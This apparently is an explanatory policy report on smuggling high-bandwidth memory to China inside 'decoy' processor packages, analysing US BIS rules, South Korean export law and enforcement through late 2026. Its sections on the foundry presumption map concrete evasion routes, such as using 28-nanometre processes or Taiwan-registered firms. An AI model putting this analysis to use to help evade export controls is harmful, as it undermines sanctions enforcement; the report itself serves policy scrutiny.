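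The next US change to the rules for AI chips eased them by introducing the case-by-case licence reviews for China, which cover chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. BIS published the change in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026, and it took effect the same day.

Under the new policy, exporters must certify that their sales to China will not delay chips for American customers. They may send China no more than half the computing power they have shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, cannot take part. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so it would not cover a package sent from Taiwan or South Korea.

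The change did not alter the controls on HBM as a product. It does not mention 3A090.c and leaves the packaged-memory exclusion unchanged, so Beijing's request for looser controls on the memory itself went unmet. HBM appears only in a note on how to calculate a chip's total memory bandwidth, as an example of memory that exporters must count.

That note is still relevant to the decoy packages because it shows that BIS can write a limit on the memory inside a finished chip. The laboratories must check the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. These checks would immediately reveal a decoy, but they apply only to exporters who seek a licence under the new policy.

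### The view in early 2026

In February 2026, AI Frontiers said that the packaged-memory breach appeared to be contained but that BIS should still warn exporters about the method, according to TechRadar. This was a fair reading of the public evidence. Faraday's revenue had fallen back, SemiAnalysis believed the trade had stopped, and nobody had publicly identified a replacement.

The judgement may have been correct at the time. The Information's broker said HBM3E prices had risen steeply in the year before November 2026, so smuggling might have grown mainly after AI Frontiers wrote. While Huawei could draw on its stockpile, its customers had less reason to pay smugglers. By September 2026, Chinese chipmakers were raising their prices as memory ran short, and the exclusion that had made the Faraday shipments possible was still in force.

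## What the memory makers and the South Korean government said and did

Samsung and SK hynix both told The Information that they comply with export rules. In a fuller version of its reply, printed by 서, SK hynix said that it follows US and South Korean export controls and has not supplied Huawei since US restrictions took effect in 2020. No public reply from the South Korean trade ministry or customs service had come to light by 6 December 2026.

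### What the companies' replies cover

A memory maker can obey every export rule and its product can still end up in a Huawei chip. On the reported route, Samsung or SK hynix would have sold the stacks to the smuggler's design firm or to a distributor, and shipped them to a place where deliveries normally need no US licence. If neither company knew what would happen to the stacks next, both replies are accurate. In those replies, neither company said what it asked its customers before selling or what it has checked since.

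SK hynix's statement about Huawei also covers only the company's own sales. Teardowns in 2025 found SK hynix HBM2E in Huawei's Ascend 910C. SK hynix began mass production of HBM2E in July 2020, less than three months before the US restrictions on Huawei took full effect, so Huawei very probably got most of those stacks from somebody else. The statement can therefore be true even though Huawei's main AI chip contains SK hynix memory. It also doesn't mention the buyers in the November reports, who are mostly Huawei's customers.

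Samsung's reply, as Stan reported it, did not mention Huawei, although Samsung had said in October 2025 that it too had stopped doing business with the company. Samsung also had a larger Chinese business to wind down than SK hynix. When Washington announced the HBM control in December 2024, China took about 20% of Samsung's HBM exports, while SK hynix sold most of its HBM to the United States, according to Asia Economy's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Samsung's sales to China were legal until the end of that month. Because of those sales, Samsung knows, or could find out, which distributors used to serve Chinese chip designers. SemiAnalysis named one of those distributors in the Faraday case of 2025.

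It is debatable how much either company could have noticed. HBM3E is scarce, and a supplier with more orders than it can fill has good reason to ask how serious a new customer is. A small design firm that wants top-grade memory for a weak processor ought to stand out. But the firm may have described a much better processor than the one it built, and it may have ordered through a distributor. The memory maker would then have seen a plausible sales forecast but not the chip itself.

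Both companies could answer much of this by checking their records for unfamiliar buyers that received HBM3E in 2025 and 2026, and asking those buyers what finished products it went into. In their reported replies, neither company mentioned such a review, or any change to customer checks or distributors' resale terms.

South Korean chipmakers have taken expensive precautions to comply with US export controls. AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, found that the rules have forced them to set up parallel supply chains, separate engineering teams and different IT systems. But AMRO described these precautions in connection with US limits on what may go to chip plants in China. A sales office in South Korea would not learn from them what a customer in Taiwan intends to do with a memory stack.

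서's account covers only Korean memory and does not mention Micron, the third large maker of HBM. The method would work just as well with a Micron stack, and the US control on bare HBM applies to all three companies' products. Korean memory is the more likely choice mainly because Samsung and SK hynix make most HBM.

### The TSMC precedent

SK hynix's answer closely resembles one TSMC gave two years earlier. In October 2024, after a teardown found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor, TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which denied having any business with Huawei.

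Despite its answer, TSMC faced a US investigation and an order to stop exporting AI chips to China, so The Information saw a similar risk for the memory makers.

The investigation's outcome is less clear. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. 서 described the investigation and the export order in November 2026 but mentioned no fine or settlement. The precedent is therefore better evidence of how quickly Washington can restrict a supplier's sales than of what the supplier eventually pays.

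In both cases a design firm stood between the manufacturer and the Chinese buyer, so the manufacturer's records showed a permitted customer. But TSMC makes each processor to its customer's own design, and could in principle have compared Sophgo's design with Huawei's. An HBM3E stack is much the same whoever orders it, so the memory maker can learn little from it and has to check the customer.

The US remedy would also have to be different. Samsung and SK hynix are already almost entirely barred from selling HBM to China, so an order to stop such sales would add little. To affect the smuggling, an order would have to cover sales to design or packaging firms outside China, which would disrupt a lot of legitimate trade, especially with Taiwan.

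In January 2025, after the TSMC affair, BIS added a presumption about advanced logic chips that moved some of the burden of proof onto foundries like TSMC. The presumption puts no similar burden on companies that sell memory.

The US government also has leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix because both run chip plants in China that depend on imported tools. Until the end of 2025, they could bring in US chipmaking equipment under a standing permission called validated end-user status. IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools* reported that annual licences have replaced it, starting with 2026. The companies will need approval again for 2027.

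AMRO warned that such periodic renewals discourage long-term investment, because a company cannot be sure that its plant will be allowed new equipment. The renewals also give US officials a way to press the companies without proving that anyone broke the law. An official who thought Samsung was careless about its distributors could make its next renewal harder. Washington is not known to have done this, and the licences cover tools and have no formal connection to HBM sales. But the possibility gives both companies a practical reason to care where their memory goes, even if their lawyers are sure that every sale was legal.

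### Whether South Korean law covers the memory

In the days after the report, South Korean newspapers repeated The Information's story without any reply from the government. The trade ministry (산업통상부) and the customs service (관세청) may have contacted the companies privately. The agencies may also have had little to announce, because the decoy packages may not break South Korean law.

South Korea controls exports through its Foreign Trade Act. The law firm Yoon & Yang sets out the requirements in *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). An exporter needs a licence for "strategic items", meaning munitions and civilian goods with military uses that appear on an official list. Some goods that are not on the list also need a licence, under what lawyers call a catch-all control.

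The list probably does not include HBM, though this is uncertain. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), the trade ministry updates the list to reflect agreements among groups of exporting countries. The main agreement for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods. BIS wrote the US control on HBM on its own authority, not as part of such an agreement.

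In 2024, South Korean officials also described the control as another country's law. That September Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, said that Korean companies should supply HBM to the United States and its allies instead of China. Asia Economy's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance* reported that he also asked Seoul to join US controls on quantum computing and chipmaking equipment. He probably would not have made the HBM appeal if South Korea had already required licences for HBM.

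When the US rule came out in December, the ministry did not announce a matching one. It said the effect on Korean companies would be limited, and that they could reduce it further by switching to export methods the US rules allowed, according to Asia Economy's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*. It also opened a consultation window for companies with questions.

That advice looks awkward in hindsight, because one of the few methods the US rule allowed was the packaged-memory exclusion. The ministry was surely thinking of legitimate chips, and nothing suggests that it foresaw decoys. But its policy from the first day was to help exporters work within the American exceptions, and the smugglers later used the largest of them.

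The ministry added 21 items to the dual-use list on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of trade measures. On 13 July 2026 it proposed another update, which would widen the controls on integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a law firm's briefing. An HBM stack is an integrated circuit, so a new entry could cover it, depending on the entry's technical limits. The US control, for example, depends on memory bandwidth density. The ministry made this proposal almost four months before the smuggling report, so it cannot have been a response to that report.

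Listing HBM as a strategic item would burden South Korea's legitimate exports. Yoon & Yang describe a law that requires a licence before any strategic item is exported, and they mention no exemption for friendly destinations. Samsung and SK hynix would then need licences for the memory they send to Taiwan for Nvidia's processors, as well as for any smuggler's order. The ministry could simplify licences for trusted buyers, but it would still be adding paperwork to one of the country's most valuable exports to catch what may be a small part of it.

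Listing bare HBM would not settle how to treat the packages either. Packaging firms in South Korea are among those said to join the memory to the decoys, and a finished package would be declared as a processor on export. Seoul would still have to decide when a package counts as memory, and the American phrase "dominant function" does little to resolve that.

### The catch-all control

If HBM is not a strategic item, the catch-all control is the remaining ground for requiring a licence. It covers unlisted goods that are, or might be, used to develop, make, use or store weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. Memory for a commercial data centre does not fit that description well. US officials have long argued that advanced computing can help a country design such weapons, and a Korean prosecutor could make the same argument, but would probably need evidence about a particular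 buyer. A stack that passes through a decoy firm, a Hong Kong courier and a Shenzhen workshop has no identifiable final user when it leaves South Korea.

Seoul can extend the catch-all control, as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine. By Yoon & Yang's count, the number of items that need such a licence for Russia grew from 57 in 2022 to 1,402. Chambers described the expansion as an effort to stay in line with the United States on Russia and Belarus. None of these accounts describes a comparable list for China, a far more important customer for South Korean chips.

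The exporter also makes the first decision about whether a product needs a licence. In March 2026 the ministry's trade security agency, 무역안보관리원, published *Yestrade 자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼*, a manual for its online classification system. An exporter chooses between goods and technology, searches for the product by keyword, checks the result and registers a classification. Exporters shipping to any of five countries of concern use a separate procedure to check for catch-all items.

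This suits a company that wants the correct answer. A design firm that wanted to export decoys would look up its product as a processor, and because the processor really is weak, an accurate lookup would show that it needs no licence. The result would be wrong only because the exporter had left out why anyone wanted the package.

South Korea has other laws for protecting chip technology, with separate approval and reporting duties for what it calls national core technologies and national advanced strategic technologies. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists these laws alongside the Foreign Trade Act. They would matter if someone took the know-how for making HBM to China, but they apply less clearly to a finished stack, since a buyer can use it without learning how to make one.

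### Who investigates

The trade ministry issues export licences. Jo reported in *Establishment of the 'Trade Security Policy Officer' Position* that the ministry had created a senior post to handle both export permits for strategic items and the prevention of technology leaks. The customs service looks for goods that leave without a licence. It set up a trade-security task force in February 2025. That December it placed investigation divisions at the Incheon and Busan customs offices and a smaller team in Seoul, and in February 2026 it added a permanent Trade Security Investigation Division.

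Yoon & Yang wrote that the new organisation has made it easier for customs to work with the trade ministry, the National Intelligence Service and two US agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. Cooperation with the US agencies could matter most for packaged memory, because US investigators are more likely to learn which design firm has been supplying Huawei's customers, and Korean customs can find out what that firm bought and where those purchases went.

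If a firm in South Korea joins the memory to the decoy, the finished package crosses the Korean border on its way to Hong Kong, and a Korean customs inspector could open it. If the packaging takes place in Taiwan or Southeast Asia, only bare HBM leaves South Korea, and customs would have no reason to stop it.

The published enforcement figures cover different periods and kinds of offence, so they are easy to confuse. *관세청, 7703억 규모 무역안보 침해 범죄 적발...5개월 만에 최대* (오, 2026) reported the customs service's totals for early 2026. On 12 October, 서울신문's *전략물자 불법수출 4년 새 134배…김도읍 의원 “대응역량 강화 시급* (2026) gave figures for a longer period, but only for strategic items.

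| Period | Offences counted | Value (billion won) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | All trade-security offences | 655.6 | 오 |
| January–May 2026 | All trade-security offences | 770.3 | 오 |
| January–May 2026 | Foreign goods passed off as Korean | 527.3 | 오 |
| January–May 2026 | Illegal exports of strategic items | 243.0 | Yoon & Yang |
| January–August 2026 | Illegal exports of strategic items | 819.9 | 서울신문 |
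| Latest five years | Illegal exports of strategic items (136 cases) | 1,246.4 | 서울신문 |

More than two thirds of the record total for January to May came from 20 cases of foreign goods passed off as Korean, which exporters typically do to avoid another country's tariffs. Strategic items made up the rest.

The strategic-items figure then rose very fast. If the two sources count the same way, customs found about 577 billion won of illegal exports between June and August, more than twice as much as in the previous five months. That is about $430 million at the exchange rate 한 used for the price of smuggled memory. A jump of that size suggests a few very large cases, though they can't be identified from the totals. 서울신문 mentioned one case of goods sent to Russia through another country.

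The newspaper's headline described a 134-fold rise in four years, which implies a starting total of only about 6 billion won. Smuggling itself is unlikely to have grown 134-fold. By 2026, customs had more investigators and exporters needed licences for many more goods, so some shipments that were illegal that year would have been legal in 2022. The figures measure what customs caught, so the rise could reflect more smuggling, better enforcement or both.

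The figures also cover all strategic goods, with no separate total for chips. If HBM is not on South Korea's list, smuggled memory would not appear in them at all. The 819.9 billion won is therefore not a measure of the trade that The Information described.

The 136 cases averaged about 9.2 billion won each, which gives some idea of the size of case customs is used to handling. At the reported Shenzhen price of $4,000 (about 5.4 million won) per stack, that would buy about 1,700 HBM3E stacks, enough for roughly 210 to 280 AI chips. This is a small number compared with the millions of stacks China is thought to have bought before the ban. The declared value at the Korean border would be lower than the Shenzhen price, so a smuggler could move enough memory for several hundred AI chips in a shipment that would look like a fairly ordinary case, judging by its declared value.

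서울신문 also reported that only three people were seconded to customs for this work. Kim Do-eup, the member of the National Assembly who drew attention to the figures, said that the country urgently needed to strengthen its capacity to respond. Customs also has its own investigators in Incheon, Busan and Seoul, but a customs office is likely to lack the specialists needed to detect decoy packages. Chip packages look alike from the outside, and an inspector would have to know what the processor can do before asking why it needs so much memory.

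### Penalties

An exporter who ships strategic items without a licence can face criminal penalties, and the government can also ban the company from exporting such items for up to three years. Yoon & Yang warned that this can happen even to exporters who did not intend to evade the rules, such as those who missed a change to the list. If HBM were a strategic item, a three-year ban would be a disaster for Samsung or SK hynix but would mean very little to a design firm that exists to order decoys.

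The law firm Yulchon found in May 2026 that courts often impose suspended sentences or fines even in large cases of unlicensed export, which it said raises doubts about deterrence. It contrasted this with the United States and Japan, which have been strengthening criminal enforcement and the confiscation of profits. Confiscation is probably the more useful threat, because at current prices smugglers can treat a modest fine as a business expense.

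Some people in the trade would be hard to deter. According to 서, the young broker who gave the $4,000 price told reporters that he was contributing to his homeland and did not think of himself as a smuggler. South Korean investigators cannot arrest him because he works in China, but they can reach the suppliers, packaging firms and freight agents in South Korea, most of whom have more to lose.

### The ministry and the chip companies

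On 28 April 2026, six months before the smuggling report, the trade ministry held its first "public–private trade security dialogue", where the subject could have come up. The ministry met ten major companies from the semiconductor, AI and quantum industries and their trade associations at the trade security agency's offices in Seoul. *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화* (안, 2026) described the meeting but did not name the companies.

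The ministry briefed them on proposed US legislation on chip exports and on new Chinese rules about supply-chain security. They also discussed proposals on chips, AI and quantum technology that the international export-control groups were considering, and how companies should respond. The ministry said it wanted to work with industry from the negotiating stage, instead of only dealing with complaints after other countries had made their rules. Yang Ki-wook, the official in charge of industrial resource security, said the government would put the national interest first and help chip exporters keep their lead.

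According to 안, the companies would want this help because South Korean exporters have to follow constantly changing American, Chinese and European rules, and a mistake can bring fines, export restrictions or a place on a foreign blacklist. The meeting was mainly about protecting Korean companies from those risks. 안 does not mention smuggling or packaged memory in the account, although the Faraday allegations had been public for a year.

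The ministry also planned to open a "trade security hotline" with the industry associations by the end of June, for urgent problems. At a Trade Security Day ceremony on 9 July, it promised to take the lead in strengthening industrial security, according to 이데일리's *무역안보의 날 기념식…산업부 "산업안보 주도적으로 강화* (2026). Both steps came before the November story, and neither was about HBM.

Such channels make it more likely that the ministry and the memory makers have talked since November without saying so. They could also help a company that noticed a suspicious order and wanted advice before filling it. But the company would have to notice the order first, and the ministry has not said publicly what a seller of HBM should look for.

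## The US rule of November 2026 and what it does about packaged memory

No public comment on the memory-smuggling reports from BIS, the wider Commerce Department or any member of Congress had been found by 6 December 2026. BIS issued a large rule on AI chips two weeks after The Information's article, but it was not a reply to the reports. Most of the rule deals with Chinese companies that rent AI chips in foreign data centres. One part changes what foundries and packaging firms must show about the chips they handle, which could stop some decoy packages. A smuggler could avoid these requirements by having the decoy processor made on an older process, or by running the design firm from Taiwan.

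### Reactions in Washington

The House Select Committee on China is probably the part of Congress most likely to take up the story. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the new rule on 16 November in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). He called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands", but he was talking about AI chips and did not mention memory.

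On 6 August, before the smuggling reports appeared, Moolenaar wrote to BIS urging it to confirm that chipmakers still had to vet their customers under a January 2025 rule (House Select Committee on China, 2026). His main example was Sophgo, for which TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers that he said went on to Huawei. His source, the SemiAnalysis article of April 2025, also described the Faraday packages, but his letter deals only with processors.

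The committee cited a public account of the packaged-memory method three months before The Information's story, but did not raise the method with BIS in the letter. The omission is understandable, since the letter concerned millions of processor dies and SemiAnalysis's passage on memory was short. Moolenaar also described TSMC's $1 billion penalty as "potential" sixteen months after Reuters first reported it, which suggests that the case was still open in August.

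### A rule about remote access

The new measure is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment on it. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around US restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The full text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and took effect that day. Under a recent executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the "SI" chips in the rule are AI chips.

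In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

Neither the announcement nor BIS's summary of the rule mentions smuggled memory. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, described the rule as long-awaited, so officials had probably been working on it well before The Information's article. A month after that article, the trade press still described the rule as a measure about processors. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026), published on 3 December, presented it as an attempt to stop advanced AI chips from being diverted.

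According to Wiley, BIS needed a new rule for data centres because it had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent the use of a chip in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. A data centre would reach it with about 570 chips that score just under 21,000, the ceiling in the January 2026 licensing policy.

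This control does not cover HBM. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the covered items as everything in entry 3A090 except 3A090.c, plus AI computers and related goods. The exception makes sense because a data centre buys finished processors and has no use for loose memory stacks.

The control could even make smuggling more profitable. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Some may not get one. A Chinese company that loses its rented Nvidia chips has more reason to buy Huawei's, and may then have to find the memory itself. The extra demand will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS has said it will decide case by case.

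### The five countries

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced semiconductors sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The Information's sources said some of the smugglers' packaging took place in Southeast Asia. If the requirement covered HBM, Samsung or SK hynix would have to apply to BIS before sending stacks to a packaging firm in Malaysia, and BIS could ask what the memory was for.

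The rule's licence requirement probably does not cover HBM. BIS's summary refers to "advanced semiconductors", which is broad enough to include memory, but BIS put the requirement in a paragraph of the regulations that it had used in January 2025 for AI processors and the computers built from them. Morrison Foerster describes the goods that need a licence as "advanced computing items". In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) illustrated that term with paragraphs a and b of entry 3A090 and left out paragraph c, which covers memory.

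The requirement would do little to stop the smugglers even if it did cover bare memory. They also use packaging firms in Taiwan and South Korea, which are not among the five countries. A finished decoy package sent out of Malaysia would raise the same classification question as before. Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions the packaged-memory exclusion, so the wording about a package's "dominant function" is presumably unchanged.

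South Korean officials may have noticed a warning that BIS added. The Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. However, the warning concerns evasion of this rule, which mostly does not cover smuggled HBM.

### How the foundry presumption works

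The part of the November rule that can affect a decoy package is an amendment to the foundry presumption, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in January 2025 after the Sophgo affair. A foundry such as TSMC often cannot tell what a chip is for. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* noted that foundries had struggled to detect customers who misstated a chip's performance. According to BIS, some contracts prevented foundries from examining the design file, and performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer could also order a die that looked harmless and have another company package it with others to make a controlled chip.

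BIS therefore based the presumption on the process used to make the chip and the approximate number of transistors in the finished package, both of which manufacturers can check for themselves.

The presumption applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced one, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centres. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained that the presumption about data centres matters because some chips meant for other uses are exempt from the licence requirement.

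The exporter then has to treat the chip as a controlled AI processor unless it can overcome the presumption. The 2025 rule gave it three ways to do so:

- The designer route is open if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer counts as "authorised". An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry must pass on to BIS.
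- The foundry route is open if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the package is below a transistor limit.
- The packager route is open if a packaging firm approved by BIS packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Micron, but no South Korean company. Other firms could count as authorised without applying until 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. Unless BIS moves the date again, a designer will then have to apply for approval to stay authorised, and the status will lapse 180 days after it applies. A firm that applied on 31 December would keep the status until the end of June 2027.

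The presence of HBM affects the transistor limit only for exports from 2027 onward. Any package with fewer than 30 billion transistors qualifies, whether or not it contains memory. A package without HBM can have up to 35 billion in 2027 and up to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028, but the limit that year is presumably still 35 billion.

The manufacturer doesn't have to count individual transistors. It multiplies the area of a die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre. Suppose a decoy processor has an area of 50 square millimetres, and the process fits 30 million transistors into each of them:

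50 × 30 million = 1.5 billion

This is a twentieth of the limit. At that density, the designer would need 1,000 square millimetres of silicon to reach 30 billion transistors, far more than a decoy needs.

The memory dies presumably do not count towards the transistor total. An HBM3E stack holds well over 100 billion bits, each with roughly one transistor, so if the dies counted, any package containing one would exceed every limit. BIS would then have had no reason to set a separate, higher limit for packages without HBM.

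The limits are therefore a poor test for decoys. BIS was looking for powerful processors, whereas a decoy package has HBM and very few transistors. A packaging firm could satisfy the rule by truthfully attesting to 1.5 billion transistors, without mentioning the memory, even though HBM packaged with so few transistors should draw an inspector's attention.

### Whether the presumption was still in force

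The legal standing of the presumption was uncertain for eighteen months. It depended on a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had put in a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce that rule. Moolenaar worried that foundries might conclude they no longer had to observe the presumption, although he believed TSMC and others were still doing so.

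In his August letter, he suggested that BIS settle the matter either by issuing guidance confirming the requirement or by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a separate worldwide licence requirement for exports by foundries and packaging firms. In November BIS rescinded the rule and kept the presumption, but its summary does not mention a new worldwide requirement.

If there is none, the presumption matters mainly where AI processors need a licence for another reason, such as the destination or a Chinese parent company. A shipment of decoy dies from a foundry to a packaging firm in Taiwan might then need no licence even if the presumption applied. The finished packages would need one to go to Hong Kong, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

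### What the rule narrows, and the effect on South Korea

How the November amendment applies to a chip depends on where its designer is. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean electronics daily ETNews, describes the change most clearly. The amendment closes the foundry and packager routes to designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in any of the five countries with the new licence requirement, and to designers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. Only the designer route remains open to them.

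Most of them would find it very hard to qualify that way. A company with a Chinese parent cannot become an approved designer. A genuine Malaysian or Singaporean firm can apply, but BIS and other agencies will examine its ownership, its record of complying with export controls and how long it has been buying advanced chips. A new company would struggle to satisfy the last of these.

이 described the new restriction's aim as stopping a kind of evasion in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide a design so that each chip stays below the transistor limit, and have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. This is the Sophgo problem with an extra step, and the restriction is well suited to stopping it.

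The foundry and packager routes had mostly served small design firms without approved status, and one report described fears that Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging firms would suffer. BIS's original list of 24 approved packaging firms included six from South Korea: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Until November, any of them could clear a small chip for a Singaporean designer by attesting to its transistor count. Now the designer needs approval from Washington, or the exporter needs a licence wherever the destination requires one, so some customers will have to wait and others will give up.

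The damage may be modest. South Korean, Taiwanese, Japanese and European designers keep all three routes, provided they have no parent company in one of the affected countries. Chips made on older processes are unaffected. TSMC and the Taiwanese packaging firms face the same restriction, so Samsung should not lose ground to them. But if Samsung's foundry has been relying on small customers to fill its plants, it is more exposed than a larger rival would be.

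As far as is known, the rule mainly burdens Samsung's business of making and packaging processors for other companies. It hardly affects Samsung's memory business, the subject of the smuggling reports. Samsung is also the only approved packaging firm that makes HBM, so if a smuggler gave it the whole job, it could see both the weak processor and the expensive memory. But smugglers have strong reason to divide the work among several companies, and nothing in the November reports suggests that Samsung packaged any decoys.

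### A decoy made on an advanced process

If a design firm orders a slow processor made at 16 nanometres, and a packaging firm joins it to a stack of HBM3E for shipment to Hong Kong, the processor is still an advanced logic chip under the rule because of how it was made. BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI processor, and the exporter has to overcome that presumption.

The new rule makes a real difference if the design firm is in Malaysia or has a parent company in China. Before 19 November, an approved packaging firm could truthfully have attested that the package had far fewer than 30 billion transistors, and that would have removed the presumption. That attestation no longer helps. The design firm would need BIS's approval, which it is very unlikely to get, so the package could not legally go to Hong Kong without a licence. The rule would therefore stop the decoy, although BIS wrote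 it to stop a different kind of evasion.

That result depends on the foundry or packaging firm knowing who owns its customer. BIS now expects foundries and chip exporters to look into direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a smuggler can register the company in the name of a friend or an employee. The published accounts do not say where the firm in The Information's story is based or who owns it besides the smuggler, so it is unclear whether the new restriction would apply to him.

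If the design firm is in Taiwan and has no Chinese parent, the rule does not stop the decoy. All three routes are open to the firm in 2026. Even if it loses its authorised status next year, the foundry or an approved packaging firm can still truthfully attest to the number of transistors. The exporter then classifies the package as it would have before November, by its actual computing power and the packaged-memory exclusion.

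The Faraday case shows how little effect the presumption has here. SemiAnalysis described the decoy as a 16-nanometre die, so the presumption would have covered it from 31 January 2025, when companies had to start complying. Faraday's revenue surged in the first quarter of that year, most of which fell after that date. If SemiAnalysis was right about what the company was shipping, the presumption did not stop the shipments. The November amendment would not have changed this, because Faraday is a Taiwanese company.

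BIS might still learn something from the quarterly reports that foundries must file on the chips they make for authorised designers. These reports must give each designer's name, the products and the quantities sold. The report for the three months to the end of October 2026 was due on 30 November. If the smuggler's firm is an authorised designer with an advanced decoy, BIS may already have its name.

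Each report also includes a form on which the foundry records warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or a freight company listed as the final destination. The foundry must investigate any unexplained warning sign before it goes ahead. But the foundry would be reporting on an ordinary, cheap processor. The suspicious purchase is the memory, and a foundry that doesn't do the packaging might never hear about it. BIS would have to compare the foundry's report with the memory maker's sales records, which the rule does not require memory makers to submit.

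### A decoy made on an older process

If the smuggler instead has the same processor made at 28 nanometres, with flat transistors, the chip falls outside the definition of an advanced logic chip and the presumption does not apply. This is true whether the design firm is in Taiwan, Malaysia or Shenzhen, and whether or not BIS has approved the packaging firm. Nobody has to attest to the number of transistors, and the foundry has nothing to report under this part of the rules.

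The exporter would go straight to the ordinary classification. The decoy in the earlier example fell far below the limits for controlled processors, and a chip that slow can be made on an older process. As before November, the package could still violate the rules on memory if processing is not its dominant function, and a known link to Huawei could make the shipment illegal either way.

An older processor might not be able to run HBM3E at full speed. That would be a serious fault for an honest chip designer, but a smuggler only needs the chip to work well enough to count as a processor.

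To change manufacturing processes, a firm that already has a 16-nanometre decoy would have to redesign it and pay for new production masks, which could interrupt shipments for some months. The new processor would then be cheaper and raise fewer questions. The smuggler could instead keep the advanced design and move the firm to Taiwan under a local owner. The new restriction is therefore likely to catch people who set up their business before November and have not yet adapted, or who do not know about the rule.

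The 16-nanometre threshold makes sense for BIS's purpose. A competitive AI processor needs an advanced process, and extending the presumption to older chips would burden the makers of enormous numbers of ordinary parts for cars and household goods. But a decoy processor doesn't have to perform well, so it can be made on an older process that the presumption doesn't cover.

### Comments on the rule

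BIS has asked for public comments on the rule's revisions and additions by 19 January 2027. It has given no sign that the packaged-memory exclusion is one of them, but the foundry presumption is, and some of the presumption's transistor limits already depend on whether a package contains HBM. A company or researcher who wanted BIS to deal with decoy packages could raise the subject in comments on the presumption. BIS may amend the rule in response but doesn't have to, and the present text will remain in force in the meantime.

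## Proposals for closing the gap

The most specific proposals came nine months before the smuggling reports. On 2 February 2026, Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula, writing in AI Frontiers, asked BIS to warn the chip industry about memory packaged for easy removal and to investigate companies that might have supplied it. They also asked Congress to reward informants and give BIS more money. Proposals raised in Washington after 2 November mostly concern Nvidia's processors, though some would work for memory too. As far as is known, none of the proposals had taken effect by 6 December.

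| Proposal | Date | Latest known standing | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published warning signs for packaged HBM | February 2026 | Suggested | BIS |
| Investigations of suppliers | February 2026 | Suggested | BIS |
| Rewards for informants | April 2025 | Bill introduced, no enactment known | Congress |
| Chip bills attached to the annual defence bill | October–November 2026 | Pending in November | Congress |
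| Bank-style duties for chip companies | November 2026 | Under discussion, by one account | Congress or BIS |
| Stack tracing, a South Korean licence, new wording for the exclusion | None | Inferences, not published proposals | Memory makers, Seoul, BIS |

### A published warning

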